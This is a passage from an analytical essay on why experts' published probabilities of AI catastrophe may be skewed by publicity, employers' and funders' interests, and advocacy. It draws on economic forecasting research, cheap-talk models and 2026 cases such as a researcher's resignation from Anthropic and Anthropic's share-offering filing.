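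The contest can still reward dated warnings about smaller events. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Jacob Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that by the end of next year "things could be out of control already". If a serious loss of control does happen in 2027, journalists will remember that he warned them, and if it doesn't, few will hold the warning against him because he said only that it could.

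### The Rolodex hypothesis

Laster and colleagues also describe an idea that they credit to Ethan Harris and call the Rolodex hypothesis, after the rotating card file once used for phone numbers. A journalist or executive who wants a range of views will call a known permanent optimist and a known permanent pessimist. Some forecasters may therefore cultivate an extreme reputation, since they get these calls whether or not their forecasts are accurate.

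The Rolodex hypothesis removes f(x) from the last term of the pay formula, so the bonus depends on how far a forecaster is from the consensus and how many others are already that far from it. In the contest, a forecaster had no reason to publish an impossible growth rate, because it could never win. Under the Rolodex hypothesis she might publish one, unless her employer also paid for accuracy. So there is no longer a reason to expect the average forecast to be right.

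Harford describes Roger Babson, an early twentieth-century forecaster who tried to apply Newton's ideas to the economy. The method worked poorly, but Babson built a business by heavily advertising the forecasts that had succeeded. An expert whom reporters call because she puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 99% doesn't need even a few successes, so publicity can reward extreme forecasts on a question that never resolves.

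Laster and colleagues suggest testing the hypothesis by checking whether forecasters who regularly stray from the consensus are always too high or always too low. This is useful for growth forecasts because there is a new number to predict every year. But people giving a p(doom) keep answering the same question, so an honest pessimist will be just as consistent as one who exaggerates for publicity.

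The hypothesis also combines two claims, that journalists prefer extreme views and that experts adopt extreme views in response. Only the second involves strategic bias. Suppose that of 100 experts, 10 put the probability of catastrophe at 90%, 80 put it at 5% and 10 put it at 0.1%. If reporters call each expert at the ends four times as often as each expert in the middle, half of all the quotations will come from the ends, even though every expert gave an honest estimate.

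### The alarmed end

In September 2026 the largest audience went to Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had just quit Anthropic after four months. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that his resignation post had more than 125 million views, while International Business Times says only "tens of millions". Either count is far more than Hubinger's reply drew. CNN, the Wall Street Journal and WIRED then interviewed him.

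He was rewarded before any outcome was known, as the Rolodex hypothesis would predict. Big Technology says that speaking out against AI companies can help a person's career by leading to podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups, but that this doesn't invalidate the warnings.

But the reward doesn't seem to have been for an extreme probability. The line that spread was Coxon's claim that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. It contains no number, and someone who put the risk at 1% could have written it. Coxon was unusual because he had worked inside two leading laboratories and had just quit one. Even that may not have been enough to get him noticed. Scripps News' *Gambling with our lives* describes him as relatively junior and reports that his post gained attention after Hubinger, who is more senior, wrote that he was correct.

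Alarm was already common. Scripps News reports that nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies had signed a letter in July asking the American government to regulate the technology. A resignation, unlike a long list of signatures, gave reporters a person with a story.

Coxon's later interviews could reflect either a desire for publicity or his sincere views. According to International Business Times, his timetable shortened as he gave more of them. In his posts he wrote of the end of the decade, but he told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic regarded the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity". He may have been learning what reporters wanted, or he may have had more room in an interview than in a post and been quoting his colleagues, as he said he was. On CNN he also volunteered that there is no risk of extinction right now because current models are not intelligent enough, which someone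 cultivating an extreme reputation would be unlikely to say on television.

Roman Yampolskiy fits the hypothesis better. A writer who wants to show how far apart experts' estimates are has a good reason to quote his 99% instead of someone else's 40%, and Field opens his survey by comparing it with LeCun's view. This explains why people quote Yampolskiy, but it isn't evidence that he chose the number in order to be quoted.

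### The sceptical end

Confident sceptics also get plenty of attention. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda and Uuk (2025) note that criticism of the idea that AI poses an existential risk is especially visible in popular media. They name Timnit Gebru, who founded an AI research institute; Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist; and Nick Clegg, who was Britain's deputy prime minister before he became an executive at Meta.

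Critics of AI extinction warnings often argue that such talk distracts people from harms AI is already doing. This is one of their main arguments, and because it concerns priorities, reporters can quote it without asking for a probability. Somebody who thought the risk was 3% could make it as sincerely as somebody who thought it was zero. The attention these critics receive is therefore weak evidence about whether the press rewards very low estimates.

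LeCun and Huang do sound certain, and newspapers print their remarks. But LeCun had won the Turing Award and Huang runs one of the world's most valuable companies, so reporters would want their opinions on AI whatever they were. To show that low numbers attract coverage, one would need an obscure expert who became well known for saying 0%, the way Yampolskiy seems to have become a fixture of these lists for saying 99%.

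Big Technology complains that only two opinions are "cutting through". One is that AI has a good chance of killing everybody, and the other is that such warnings are marketing for AI companies. The second opinion is an accusation about motives and doesn't imply any particular probability. An expert who says the risk is 0.5%, and that her colleagues are sincere but mistaken, holds neither opinion.

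### Why 10% was the number people repeated

Reporters featured Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% even though other experts had already given 70%, 80% and 99%, so they do not seem to have simply wanted the most extreme figure. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* put his figure first in its headline, ahead of Coxon's resignation. Xataka's *Están jugando con nuestras vidas* opened by calling the figure viral, then argued that it meant nothing because it could as easily have been 90% or 0%.

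Timing may explain some of the sudden interest in Hubinger's post. The figure alone can't explain it, because it had been in circulation for years, and Hinton had given 10 to 20% on BBC radio in December 2024. Harford finds it unclear why the post drew such a strong reaction, and suggests the recent attack on Hugging Face or Hubinger's cheerful exclamation mark.

Hubinger's job probably mattered more to the publicity than the exact size of his estimate. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that most non-technical people, including journalists, hear "10%" from Anthropic's alignment science lead and assume it is an expert estimate. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, similarly complains that the percentage sounds scientific and lends authority to an otherwise wild claim. Both pieces gave the number more publicity while trying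 to discourage the use of such numbers. Scripps News reported that Hubinger put the chance at *under* 10%, when he had written that it was above 10%, but its article was otherwise just as alarming.

These facts would fit a weaker version of the Rolodex hypothesis, in which a figure attracts the most coverage if it is far from what the public expects but still believable. Although 10% is moderate among AI safety researchers, it is probably shocking to a reader who has never considered the question. Big Technology gives "10% or higher" as an example of the alarmed side's claims.

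Suppose readers expect an estimate of 1%, and an estimate's news value is its distance from 1% in log-odds, multiplied by the chance that readers take it seriously. The distance is 2.4 for an estimate of 10% and 9.2 for one of 99%. The 10% estimate therefore has more news value if readers are at least four times as likely to take it seriously as the 99% estimate, which is easy to imagine when it comes from someone inside a leading laboratory.

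This kind of reward would distort estimates differently from the one in the original hypothesis. An expert who believed the risk was 60% and wanted to be on television would have a reason to give a number closer to 10 or 20%, and one who believed it was 1% would have a reason to give a higher one. The published estimates would then cluster in the middle, much as they would if the experts were herding.

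### What studies of news coverage measure

A brief search found no study comparing the probabilities experts state with how much coverage they receive. Without one, the case for or against the Rolodex hypothesis in AI rests on examples like those above, and anyone could pick different ones.

The closest research counts which people or risks appear in the news. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites a 2019 finding, covering thirty years of American and British news, that the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. An earlier project at Oxford's Reuters Institute, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, also examined which academics journalists quote in AI stories. The concentration found in 2019 would be expected if journalists kept calling the same few people, but the finding doesn't show whether they call them for their extreme opinions. It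 also dates from before p(doom) was a common interview question.

Other researchers have sorted AI news by topic. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) covers countries in the Global North and the Global South. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covers six countries and finds that the press tends to emphasise social, economic and environmental risks. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found coverage of AI largely positive and focused on the economy. These findings suggest that the press does not favour stories about catastrophe above all others.

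Readers may want more coverage of AI disaster than editors supply. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* reports a since-deleted tweet in which a Guardian writer said his article on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as the one on best cases. This is a second-hand account of one writer's remark about two articles. It also compares worst cases with best cases, while testing the Rolodex hypothesis would require comparing high estimates of the probability of disaster with moderate ones.

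A researcher could make that comparison by taking AI experts who gave a probability in a survey before any journalist had interviewed them about it, and counting how often each appeared in the news over the following years. She would have to compare people of similar seniority in similar jobs, so as not to mistake the effect of Hinton's fame for the effect of his number. If experts at both ends of the range appeared most often, that would support the original hypothesis, while a peak somewhere around 10 or 20% would support the weaker one. To find strategic bias, she would then have to survey the same experts again and see whether those who had rarely appeared had moved their numbers towards the ones that got the most coverage.

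## Employers and funders with a stake in the answer

*Sponsor bias* is a shift in forecasts towards what benefits the forecaster's employer or funder. A forecaster who wants publicity can get it with a high number or a low one, but her employer may prefer one over the other. A company that exports cars, for example, benefits when its currency falls, and a bank that has just sold a company's shares to the public benefits when they rise. The bias can be strategic, or it can reflect a sincere belief shaped by the job.

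### Exporters, underwriters and ambitious analysts

In 1990 the economist Takatoshi Ito analysed a survey in which Japanese companies forecast the yen-dollar exchange rate. According to the summary in *Strategic Bias and Professional Affiliations of Macroeconomic Forecasters* (Ashiya 2009), exporters expected a weaker yen than the other companies did, and importers expected a stronger one. Both groups forecast what would suit them, since a weak yen raises the value of exporters' foreign earnings and a strong yen makes imports cheaper.

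Ito called these "wishful expectations", and they may well have been sincere. One company's survey answer barely affects a currency, so an exporter's forecaster had little to gain by misreporting.

Ashiya looked for the same pattern in 26 years of growth forecasts from 53 Japanese institutions. Banks, securities firms, trading companies and insurers sell more when the economy grows, while research institutes have little stake in growth. If forecasts were biased towards employers' interests, the research institutes should have been the most pessimistic group. Instead, they were significantly more optimistic than the others, and the banks' forecasts for the following year were lower than average. Ashiya also notes that Laster and colleagues had found no such bias in American growth forecasts. An employer's interest in the outcome therefore doesn't reliably bias the forecast.

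The evidence is stronger where the forecast itself earns the employer money. Roni Michaely and Kent Womack (1999) studied companies that had recently gone public. The bank that manages such a share sale, the underwriter, also employs equity analysts. In the month after the quiet period ended and analysts could first comment, the underwriters' analysts issued about 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts at other firms. The shares they recommended then did worse than those recommended by analysts at other firms. Underwriters examine a company closely before selling its shares, so their analysts should, if anything, have chosen better.

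Investors reacted less to the underwriters' recommendations than to other analysts', but Michaely and Womack concluded that they still hadn't allowed for the full bias. Even here some of the bias could be sincere, because a bank whose analyst already overrates a company is more likely to win its business.

Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik (2003) followed the careers of about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage firms between 1983 and 2000. Accurate analysts were more likely to move up to a prestigious firm, but among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus did better. For analysts covering companies that their own firm had underwritten, optimism mattered more and accuracy mattered less. Ambitious analysts therefore had a personal incentive to shade their forecasts upward.

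### A shift of size β

Marinovic and colleagues treat bias as a motive alongside reputation and the contest for publicity. A minimal version of the idea needs only one new quantity. Let E be the forecaster's best estimate, f the forecast she publishes and x the outcome. She loses a(f − x)² for inaccuracy, where a is how much accuracy counts in her pay, and her employer pays her 2β for every unit by which f is higher. Her expected pay is greatest at

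f = E + β/a

If accuracy has a weight of one, an analyst shifts her forecast by β. If she expects a profit of 10 and her β is 2, she publishes 12. If β is negative, she shifts her forecast down.

An audience that knows β can undo the shift. If she publishes 12, it subtracts 2 and recovers her estimate of 10. She then can't fix the problem by publishing her real estimate, because the audience would read 10 as 8. The shift misleads only people who don't know about it or who, like the investors Michaely and Womack studied, subtract too little.

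This is harder with a p(doom) because nobody scores it, so a is close to zero and the formula puts no limit on the shift. In practice the shift is limited, because the speaker would lose credibility if she gave an absurd number. The audience also has to know the sign of β. If an expert believes 10%, her employer's interest might lead her to double the odds and state 18%, or to halve them and state 5%. A listener who instead hears 10%, and thinks doubling and halving equally likely, can conclude that she believes either 5% or 18%. He should trust the number less, but he has no reason to adjust it up or down.

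So it isn't enough to point out that Amodei or Hubinger works for a company with a lot of money at stake. In finance, everyone knew that the underwriter wanted the share price to go up.

### How warnings could help an AI company

Anthropic's critics think its commercial interests lead it to overstate the risks of AI. In June 2025 Jensen Huang said that Amodei considers AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. That October David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to capture its regulators. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) describes a faction in Silicon Valley that regards Amodei as a "doomer" who wants to shut out the competition. Amodei called Huang's account an outrageous lie and said he wanted a "race to the top" in which rivals copy good safety practices.

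The critics' case rests on several premises of varying strength. One is that a warning advertises the product, since a technology powerful enough to end civilisation can presumably also do useful work such as writing software. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report, calls the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential Anthropic's main selling point "in some ways". This premise is more plausible for investors, who are buying a share of whatever AI becomes in ten years, than for business customers, who can try a model before paying for it and don't need a probability of extinction to learn whether it writes good code.

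The same report observes that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing its caution. The State of AI, a newsletter, argues that the company has lost unusually little by talking about existential risk, and that the subject has set it apart from rivals. But the selling point is the claim that Anthropic is safer than its rivals, and a high p(doom) from its own staff does little to support that. In the post that gave his estimate, Hubinger also wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

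Warnings may also attract recruits, as Jacob Coxon's case suggests. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that he had left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety work. He specialized in pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities, so the reputation brought Anthropic someone who builds more powerful models.

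The last premise, which Sacks relied on, is that alarm leads to rules that hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in September 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors but not on start-ups. An industry-wide slowdown might suit Anthropic better, because the leading companies would keep their lead. But Altman and Musk, who run two of the rivals, supported Amodei's call for one, and they probably wouldn't have if it plainly favoured him.

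None of these premises requires a particular number. A company that benefits from sounding worried gets most of the benefit by saying the danger is serious, and it's hard to see what it would gain by having an employee say 25% when he believes 10%.

### How warnings could hurt it

The most expensive response a government could make to such a warning is to halt the training of new models. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that this revenue depends largely on how much customers use the models, while many of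 the costs are fixed. Anthropic therefore needs growth, which a pause would threaten.

Public estimates can also expose a company to liability. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic has told investors a catastrophic incident could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover. After a smaller disaster, victims' lawyers could quote any probability an executive had given as evidence that the company knew of the risk.

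Anthropic lists its public positions as a risk to its business. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, citing Politico, reports that the company foresees investigations, selective enforcement, trouble with government contracts and visa decisions that affect its employees, and that its executives' statements have already drawn criticism from influential politicians and regulators. Those statements cover much more than extinction, and the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow certain military uses, not after it issued a warning. Still, if Anthropic was using fear to win over the American government, it had gained little from doing so.

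The effect on the share price is harder to judge. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research told the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that ordinary investors had every reason to question Anthropic's path. He was less concerned with humanity's survival than with whether misbehaving models would stop the business from growing. Yet the offering in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares sold for $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and opened at $111.50.

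Critics can say that two months of extinction headlines did the company no harm. Defenders can point out that at $83 a share it was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting all employee shares, which was less than the $2 trillion that people had discussed in early October. Nobody can know what the price would have been if Hubinger had kept quiet.

In theory, the risk of extinction shouldn't affect the share price. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone. Investors collect only if humanity survives, so they can ignore a rise in p(doom) from 10% to 25%, as could a forecaster scored only by survivors. A warning still matters to them because it makes them think about regulation, lawsuits and smaller accidents, which they can't ignore.

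The sign of β for an AI developer depends on the audience. Sounding careful helps with recruits and cautious customers, but a vivid number is a liability with regulators, courts and insurers. For a junior employee with no instructions, the safest guess about what the company wants is probably "worried, but vague". The direction is clearer for Nvidia, which sells the chips and would lose orders in a slowdown. Huang's 0% is the number you would expect given that interest, though that doesn't make it insincere.

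### What Coxon gave up

Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, is a difficult case for people who suspect that warnings about AI are marketing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have become his to keep. He told her that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" Anthropic's valuation.

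Economists call an action a *costly signal* if people would be unlikely to take it unless they held the belief it conveys, because they would lose too much. A post on X usually isn't one, but a researcher who only wanted attention could have waited until November, collected the shares and then posted the same words. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, 19 November, so he could have turned some of the shares into cash within a couple of weeks. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* concludes that this sacrifice makes the warning harder to dismiss, which seems right as far as his sincerity goes.

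It is unclear how much Coxon gave up, because Mills doesn't give the value of the shares. Resigning before a giant share sale also makes better news than resigning after it, so anyone who wanted to be heard had a reason not to wait. And Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI. His post may have made him richer if warnings raise the value of AI companies generally, but if they lower it, he lost money on those shares as well as the ones he gave up. So we can't tell how much he sacrificed without knowing how warnings affect the value of AI companies, which is the question his sacrifice was supposed to help answer.

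He both praised and criticized Anthropic, which fits neither an advertisement nor a grudge. He told Mills that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and Reporter.gr reports that he found its safety efforts sincere. But in his resignation post, printed in translation in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, he wrote that neither of his employers was behaving responsibly.

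The post also answers the old objection that nobody who believed in the danger would keep building the technology. Coxon says people at Anthropic think no one else will act responsibly and so feel they must build it first. If he is right, working at an AI company is weak evidence that a person secretly holds a low p(doom).

The researcher who quit Anthropic didn't give a number, so his sacrifice can't support one. It also doesn't prove his claim about what his colleagues believe. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger agreed with him while still employed there, which is better evidence for that claim.

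### OpenAI's exit agreements

An earlier departure put more money at risk. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose p(doom) was 70%, refused to sign, though he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

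After the report, Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms, and OpenAI dropped them and released former employees from the promise. Kokotajlo never lost the money he had been willing to give up, but when he made the choice, he didn't know he would keep it. Few people who have stated a p(doom) have risked so much money on their general view of the danger, though his choice would fit a belief that the risk was 40% equally well.

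The agreements are also rare direct evidence that an AI company wanted its former staff to keep quiet. They covered all criticism, including complaints about managers and pay, and companies in other industries use similar terms, so they don't show that OpenAI specifically feared talk of extinction. Still, because of the agreements, the silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is very weak evidence of what they believed.

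### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. It published the full version on 26 October. OpenAI also filed a confidential draft in June but has not published an S-1. Sam Altman said in September that the company would not go public in 2026, and gave safety as the reason (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*; Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has since said that it could be ready in 2027 (Perez, 2026, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*).

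An S-1 matters here because investors can sue the company, its directors, the officers who signed it and the banks that sold the shares if the filing contains a material falsehood or leaves out something important. An answer on a conference stage carries much less legal risk. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked in September how the lawyers would handle the end of civilisation, which it called "a doozy of a risk factor".

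Anthropic devoted 93 of its filing's 335 pages to risks. SpaceX, which owns Musk's xAI, had earlier devoted about 38 of 277, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, even though Musk has put the risk of AI destroying humanity at 20%. The wording of these sections is a better guide to what a company believes than their length. Investors can sue over a risk the company left out but will hardly ever sue over one it exaggerated, so lawyers have reason to add pages.

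| Subject | In speech or online | In the S-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | Amodei: 25% that things go "really, really badly". Hubinger: above 10% that AI kills everyone within ten years | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Readiness | Hubinger: no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence | Anthropic can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate |
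| Speed | Amodei: within 6 to 12 months, AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet | Models may improve faster than Anthropic can evaluate and safeguard them |
| Slowing down | Amodei: Anthropic will take "as long as is necessary" | On thezvi's reading, Anthropic will pace development only if the industry does |

The passages about extinction that reporters have quoted give no probability. Anthropic says the danger depends on poor safeguards and oversight, and Newsbeast reports that the company attributes the warning to researchers and policymakers. thezvi complains that existential risk is mentioned briefly and only in the passive voice, and that the company plays down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal business.

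Comparing the two columns doesn't show which is closer to what Anthropic's executives believe. Lawyers would remove a figure like 25% whatever Amodei thought, because a number, unlike "could", can turn out to be wrong. The outcome he put at 25% was also vague. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports his explanation that "really, really badly" covered destabilised societies and severe misuse as well as existential threats, and the S-1 warns of all of these.

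The comparison counts against the crudest version of the marketing theory. If Anthropic thought that talk of extinction raised its value, the share offering was its best chance to use it, yet it chose the mildest wording available. The founders' letter to investors comes closest to the sales pitch that critics describe, with the remark that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". A defender of the theory could answer that by October every investor had already heard the frightening version elsewhere.

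The last row of the table is the most awkward for Anthropic. In a message on the day of the listing, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei promised "unequivocally" to pace the training and deployment of AI systems and not to bend to business or political pressure. thezvi reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators on its own, that any other measure must apply to the whole industry, and that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to build better AI. The founders have 50.1% of the votes, so shareholders can't force them to break the promise, but competitors might.

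Spending is another way to check whether a company acts on its stated estimates, but the draft S-1 gave no figure for safety. Hindustan Times reports a separate disclosure that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. One might expect someone who puts the chance of disaster at 25% to devote more. But that person might also think, as Coxon says many at Anthropic do, that falling behind would leave the danger just as large and put someone more careless in charge.

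The law disciplines the S-1's claims about accidents and lawsuits much more than its claims about extinction, which would leave nobody to sue.

### Grants, gifts and political money

Researchers outside the companies also depend on funders. Two of the largest private funders of AI safety research are Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Most of the money Coefficient Giving distributes comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Both men fund the work because they consider the danger serious, so an applicant could reasonably guess that β is positive. But Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021 and Moskovitz took part in it, so changes in Anthropic's value affect them too.

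Open Philanthropy has tried not to pay for agreement. In 2023 it ran an essay contest with prizes for changing its mind about AI in either direction, and one of the top prizes went to an essay arguing that market prices didn't reflect an expectation of transformative AI soon. It has also kept funding surveys in which forecasters gave very low probabilities of extinction, which a funder seeking high estimates would be unlikely to do.

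*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, examined computer science faculty at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. It isn't obvious whether such donors would prefer high or low estimates of AI catastrophe, since Google's AI chief signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and Meta's AI chief mocked the idea that AI could cause extinction.

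In medicine, sponsorship can affect research when the sponsor's wishes are plain. Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) reviewed drug and device studies and found that those funded by the manufacturer were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions. A manufacturer always wants its product to work, but the professors the Abdallas studied have no such clear idea of what their donors want. The donors probably influence which questions the professors study more than the probability of catastrophe they would give a journalist.

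It is clearer which way funding would bias estimates on the sceptical side. In August 2025 Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with stakes in many AI start-ups, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI rules. The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity was a category error, and that some who promoted it were "bootleggers" who stood to profit from regulation. By the same reasoning, he stands to profit if AI is not regulated. People whom such a fund employs or commissions have as much reason to give a low estimate of the risk as a safety group's grantees have to give a high one. In both cases, the financial interest is only a reason to look for other evidence.

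Sceptics often claim that safety researchers have a large incentive to exaggerate the danger, because their jobs exist only as long as donors are afraid. The usual reply is that anyone who wanted to be rich would do something else. Safety researchers need skills similar to those of the people who build the models, and building models can pay far more. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

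The reply is good evidence of why people enter the field, but weaker evidence of what they do afterwards. A researcher who took a pay cut out of sincere fear, but five years later puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, would lose her job, friends and standing if she said so. The reply is also weak for safety staff at Anthropic, who may hold shares in a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

A better objection to the sceptics' claim is that one person's p(doom) hardly changes how much money the whole field receives. Suppose 1,000 researchers share $200 million a year, and one of them raises the total by a tenth of a percent by stating 30% instead of 10%. The field gains $200,000, and her share of it is $200. Hong and Kubik's analysts were different because the optimists themselves got the promotions. Safety researchers face that kind of incentive only if an employer or grant-maker rewards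 individuals for giving high estimates. Nobody has yet followed their careers, as Hong and Kubik followed the analysts', to find out whether any does.

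## Advocacy: stating a number in order to change policy

An unpaid campaigner can still have a reason to misstate a probability. She may overstate the risk to hurry governments she thinks are too slow to restrict AI, or understate it to hold back regulation she thinks would do more harm than the technology. Sponsor bias depends on who pays the speaker, but this motive comes from her own aims, so it should persist if she changes jobs.

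Many people have both motives, and outsiders can rarely separate them. But advocacy works just as well on a question that never resolves, because the campaigner benefits as soon as a minister acts on her number.

### Why a campaigner's exact number tells a listener so little

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker knows more but wants a slightly different outcome than the listener does.

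Suppose a risk is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. An expert knows its size, but the official who must choose how strict a policy to adopt, also on a scale from 0 to 1, doesn't. The official wants the strictness to equal the risk, but the expert always wants it 0.1 higher. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen policy and their own preferred one.

If the official believed whatever the advocate said, she would report a risk of 0.5 as 0.6. Once he allowed for that, she would exaggerate further, so no exact number would stay credible. The same is true when a forecaster is protecting her reputation.

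She can still credibly tell him whether the risk is below or above 0.3. If he hears "below", his best guess is the middle of that range, 0.15, and if he hears "above", it is 0.65. She has no reason to lie, because a false message would never bring the policy closer to what she wants than the true one.

| True risk | Policy she wants | What she says | Policy he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | Below 0.3 | 0.15 |
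| 0.25 | 0.35 | Below 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | Either | 0.15 or 0.65 |
| 0.35 | 0.45 | Above 0.3 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | Above 0.3 | 0.65 |

The cut-off has to be the point at which she doesn't mind which message she sends. Call it c. The official chooses c/2 after one message and (1 + c)/2 after the other, and the policy she wants at the cut-off, c + 0.1, must lie halfway between them:

c + 0.1 = c/2 + 1/4, so c = 0.3

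She can't add a third message. The same condition makes each range 0.4 wider than the one below it, so three ranges would take up at least 1.2 (0 + 0.4 + 0.8), but only 1 is available.

If she said "62%", the official would still understand only "above 0.3" and choose 0.65, as he would if she had said 35% or 95%. An exact percentage from a known advocate therefore gives a rational listener no more information than the vague message does.

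Her concessions are more informative than her warnings, because "below 0.3" leaves a much narrower range than "above 0.3". For an opponent of regulation who wants the policy 0.1 lower, the cut-off is 0.7, and he is more informative when he says the risk is above 0.7. When Jacob Coxon, while campaigning to raise alarm, told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, listeners had good reason to believe him on that point.

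Distrust leaves both the official and the advocate worse off. His average loss is about 0.031, compared with zero if she were always honest, and hers is 0.041, compared with 0.010. She would gain by binding herself to tell the truth, but if she only promised to and he trusted her, she would gain by breaking the promise. If she wanted only 0.02 more strictness than he does, she could credibly send five different messages, and if she wanted 0.25 more, she could send none. Crawford and Sobel show more generally that talk is more informative when the two people's preferences are closer.

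### What the model needs from an AI campaigner

In this model, an expert has a motive to exaggerate when she and the official disagree about how much risk justifies action, not about how large the risk is. If she believes the risk is 10% and trusts the official to respond as she would, she can simply tell him 10%. But if she thinks a 5% risk justifies halting AI development and knows that he would wait for 20%, she has a reason to say 25%. People who count the loss of all future generations as part of the harm of extinction may well have a lower threshold than a minister.

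The listener also has to know which way the speaker leans. That is hard to tell with an employee of an AI company, but a member of a group that campaigns for a pause has made their position public. In that respect advocacy is the easiest of these biases to correct for, although readers who don't know that a quoted expert is a campaigner will still take her number at face value.

A campaigner can escape the limit by offering information that listeners can verify. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with theories in which a speaker can withhold such information but can't lie about it. Safety test results are closer to that kind of information, while a p(doom) is nearly pure cheap talk. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studies speakers who use both cheap talk and a channel where misreporting carries a penalty. Executives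 who give a percentage on stage and then sign a share prospectus are in roughly that position.

### Bank forecasts before the Brexit vote

Some of the best evidence that forecasters skew their numbers to influence a political decision comes from Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. *Biased Forecasts and Voting* (Bizzotto, Cipullo and Reslow, 2024) models a forecaster who wants one side to win but also wants to keep a reputation for honesty. She can exaggerate the benefits of the option she favors or the harm of the one she opposes. Exaggerating the harm is safer when voters will probably reject that option, because then nobody finds out what it would have done.

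Banks had a lot to lose if Britain left the EU, and most people expected it to stay. Bizzotto and colleagues used a monthly survey collected by the British Treasury and found that financial institutions overestimated the short-term damage to growth from leaving by 0.73 percentage points more than other forecasters did. The two groups' forecasts for growth if Britain stayed didn't differ. Financial institutions that newspapers had mentioned more often in the past overestimated the damage by a further 0.4 points. By the end of 2016 the gap had almost disappeared.

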